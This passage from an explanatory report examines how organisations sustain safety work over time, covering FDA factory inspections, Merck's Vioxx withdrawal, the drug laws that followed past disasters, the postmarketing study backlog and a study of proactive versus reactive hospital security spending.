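Mergers made the decline worse, while acquisitions halted it. Anand explained the difference in Illinois News Bureau's *Tendency of operational routines to falter is widespread but fixable*. After a merger, managers argue over who is in charge and employees worry about their jobs. In an acquisition, a healthier company usually buys a weaker one and may bring better quality controls. This suggests that new leadership does not always cause safety routines to lapse, and that much depends on what the new leaders demand.

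Factories also differed considerably. According to the Medical Industry Leadership Institute's *Better, But for How Long?* (2014), safety work declined less at companies with several factories than at those with only one. The trade magazine Pharma Manufacturing reported that senior managers at the best factories insisted on safety routines even when costs or deliveries were under pressure, and ran internal checks. The researchers recommended mock inspections involving senior managers. Richard Manning, an economist who commented on the study for the institute, found the basic result unsurprising and thought the data could not show how to prevent such lapses.

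The FDA does not inspect factories at random, which could distort the findings. If inspectors return sooner to factories with known problems, short gaps between inspections will often coincide with poor inspection results. The true decline over time would then be steeper than it looks.

Regulators' effort can fade too. FDA Law Blog's *Somewhere in Time* reports that the FDA carried out more than 1,300 inspections of drug quality in 2019, before the pandemic. RAPS's *FDA's drug quality report notes significant uptick*, an article from a society for regulatory specialists, reports 522 inspections in the 2022 fiscal year, 972 in 2024, and 4,619 factories on the FDA's list. If every inspection covered a different factory, inspectors would visit each one about every nine years at the 2022 rate and about every five at the 2024 rate.

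### Vioxx

A company's own evidence can lead it to withdraw a valuable product. Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999 as an arthritis treatment that would damage the stomach less than older painkillers. Its sales reached about $2.5 billion in 2003. On September 30, 2004, Merck withdrew the drug worldwide because of a trial it was funding itself.

The trial tested whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the colon. Among 1,287 patients who took Vioxx, 46 had a heart attack, a stroke or a similar event, compared with 26 of the 1,299 who took a placebo, or about one additional event for every 64 patients. Merck withdrew Vioxx within about a week of learning the result, without an order from any regulator. The following February, an FDA advisory panel voted 17 to 15 that Vioxx could be sold again, so Merck had gone further than many outside experts thought necessary.

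Merck had seen a warning more than four years before it withdrew Vioxx, which makes the withdrawal a less clear case of risk-driven effort. In 2000, a trial with about 8,000 arthritis patients recorded 20 heart attacks among those on Vioxx and four among those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. For this to explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent about 80% of heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. The trial left some room for doubt because it had no placebo group and used a high dose. Merck kept selling the drug, and its label did not describe the findings until 2002.

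In 2008, Bruce Psaty and Richard Kronmal used documents from lawsuits over Vioxx to report that Merck's own analysis in April 2001 had found more deaths among Alzheimer's patients who took the drug than among those who took a placebo. Merck had not given that analysis to the FDA promptly, but it denied hiding the risks. As with General Motors' ignition switch, lawsuits gave outsiders access to evidence that only the company had held.

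Merck's responses to the two trials suggest that it acted on its own risk estimate only when the evidence left almost no other interpretation. The threat of lawsuits may also have mattered in 2004, because continuing to sell Vioxx after a placebo trial had shown harm would have been very hard to defend in court. In the model from the first section, that result raised both r, the estimated danger, and q, the chance that outsiders would hold the company to account.

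Merck had a financial reason to wait for stronger proof before withdrawing Vioxx. It sold the drug for four and a half years after the first warning, and in 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion, roughly two years of Vioxx sales, to settle most of the lawsuits. This comparison understates the penalty, because sales are larger than profit and Merck also had large legal costs. But a penalty that comes years later, if at all, does little to offset the immediate loss from withdrawing a drug.

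### Three disasters and the laws that followed

After well-known disasters, Congress required drug makers to test new medicines before selling them and to do several other kinds of safety work.

| Disaster | Law | Work it made routine |
|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, 1938 | Showing that a new drug is safe before selling it |
| Thalidomide, 1957–1961 | Kefauver–Harris Amendments, 1962 | Proving in controlled studies that a drug works; following good manufacturing practice |
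| Vioxx, withdrawn in 2004 | FDA Amendments Act, 2007 | Studying serious risks after approval when the FDA requires it; publishing trial results |

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee dissolved sulfanilamide, a drug for bacterial infections, in a poisonous solvent. It had not tested whether the mixture was safe, and no law required it to. More than 100 people died, many of them children. Congress had been debating a stronger drug law since 1933, and the deaths led it to pass one.

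Thalidomide, a sedative that many women took during pregnancy, caused malformed limbs or other defects in more than 10,000 babies around the world. The United States had few cases because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, had repeatedly refused to approve the drug without better evidence of its safety. American newspapers told Kelsey's story in the summer of 1962, and Congress passed a new law that October.

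That law mainly required proof that a drug works, which would not have prevented the thalidomide disaster, since thalidomide did work as a sedative. This requirement came from a bill by Senator Estes Kefauver, whose inquiry had begun with the high price of medicines. Hoffman found the same pattern in the chemical industry, where the response to a disaster depended on what legislators were already debating.

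All three laws followed public harm, so outside pressure can explain their timing. Like the rules for chemical plants, they made companies produce their own risk estimates. A drug maker must run safety tests even if it has never had a scandal and its managers don't remember 1937. Elixir Sulfanilamide might have failed even a simple animal test.

### Studies that companies owe after approval

The 2007 law makes it possible to check whether companies keep up safety work years after a drug has left the news. Even large trials can miss rare side effects, so the FDA sometimes approves a drug on condition that the company studies it further. The FDA calls such a study a requirement if a law or regulation demands it, and a commitment if the company agreed to it in writing without being legally obliged to. Before 2007, the agency could require these studies only in a few situations, such as when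 it had approved a drug early, based on incomplete evidence of its benefit. The law also let it require studies of known or suspected serious risks.

Congress also told the FDA to review all studies still open when the law took effect and to report on them each year. *The Seventeenth Review of the Backlog of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments* gives the results for the FDA's drug centre up to the end of 2024.

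| Annual review | Fulfilled | Released | Still open | Status unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 209 | 47 | 1,226 | 69 |
| Fifth | 900 | 272 | 383 | 0 |
| Tenth | 1,076 | 392 | 85 | 0 |
| Seventeenth | 1,119 | 406 | 28 | 0 |

Companies had fulfilled 72% of the obligations by the seventeenth review. The FDA had released them from another 26%, because the study was no longer feasible or useful, or because the company had formally withdrawn its application. Only 2% remained open. These figures are fairly encouraging, since most of the drugs had stopped attracting public attention long ago. They may also understate how well companies usually do, because the backlog excludes studies that companies had finished quickly and that were closed by 2007.

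Still, a release can mean that nobody answered the original question, and some answers came very late. The FDA caused some of the delay. At the first review, it had not yet closed 565 studies for which companies had already submitted final reports. The annual reports to Congress probably helped clear the backlog, because they gave officials a reason to keep asking about old studies.

The record for newer studies is less favourable. Of the 316 studies that the FDA required in the 2018 fiscal year, companies had fulfilled 35% by September 2024, and 24% were delayed, meaning they had missed a date in their original schedule, according to RAPS's *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule*. An unfinished study is not necessarily a sign of neglect, since a study of long-term effects can take more than six years.

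Among all open studies, 70% of the required ones and 80% of the voluntary ones were on schedule. Companies can decline to promise a difficult study but cannot refuse one that the law requires, so the difference does not show that voluntary promises work better than legal duties. The FDA also counts a study as on schedule if it is not yet due to start.

Companies must send the FDA a yearly progress report for each drug with open studies, a simple task that depends little on how difficult the studies are. FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* shows that 750 of these reports were due in the 2024 fiscal year. The agency received 78% on time and 9% late. The other 13% did not arrive during the year, even though the FDA can take enforcement action against companies that fail to carry out required studies. A permanent duty evidently keeps most companies working after attention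 has moved on, but someone still has to press the rest to comply.

### Security before and after a failure

Hospitals provide a direct comparison between organisations that invest in safety before a failure and those that wait for one. Kwon and Johnson (2014), in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, studied how well 2,386 American healthcare organisations protected patients' data from 2005 to 2009. They called investments made before a breach proactive and those made in response to one reactive.

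Kwon and Johnson used a hazard model, which estimates how different factors change the rate at which failures occur. A hazard ratio of 1 means a factor makes no difference, and a ratio of 0.9 means it goes with a 10% lower failure rate. In one version of the analysis, they estimated each organisation's spending from its size and the typical prices of tools such as firewalls, encryption and intrusion detection.

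| Factor | Hazard ratio | Clearly different from 1? |
|---|---|---|
| One more unit of proactive spending | 0.960 | Yes |
| One more unit of reactive spending | 0.998 | No |
| A legal mandate, with no security spending | 0.212 | Yes |
| Change in the proactive ratio under a mandate | × 1.032 | Yes |
| Change in the reactive ratio under a mandate | × 1.016 | No |

Each unit of proactive spending went with a 4% lower failure rate, while reactive spending made almost no difference. Under a legal mandate, each unit of proactive spending went with a failure rate only about 1% lower (0.960 × 1.032 = 0.991). Ten units would lower the failure rate by about 34% without a mandate and by about 9% with one.

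The model still links the mandate to a 79% lower failure rate for an organisation with no security spending. The mandate also weakens the benefit of proactive spending, but this would cancel the advantage only above about 48 units of such spending. The mandate may have brought careless hospitals up to a basic standard, leaving less for additional spending to improve.

According to Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*, Kwon and Johnson favoured another explanation, that an organisation under a mandate may try to satisfy the rule rather than analyse the threats it faces. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) similarly argued that some hospitals adopt security measures mainly as a symbol, which affects how much protection the measures provide. For example, a hospital could buy an intrusion detector to satisfy an auditor but have nobody read its alerts.

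The evidence that proactive spending works better than reactive spending is weaker than it looks from the figures. In *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?*, Eric Johnson urged healthcare organisations to "stop chasing the past" because proactive investment was more effective and cheaper. But hospitals did not choose at random when to invest. Those that invested before any breach may also have had better managers and more careful staff, and those that invested afterwards had already shown a weakness. Kwon and Johnson corrected for this self-selection, though probably not completely. A hospital that improves its monitoring after a breach may also detect later breaches it would previously have missed, making reactive investment look less useful than it was.
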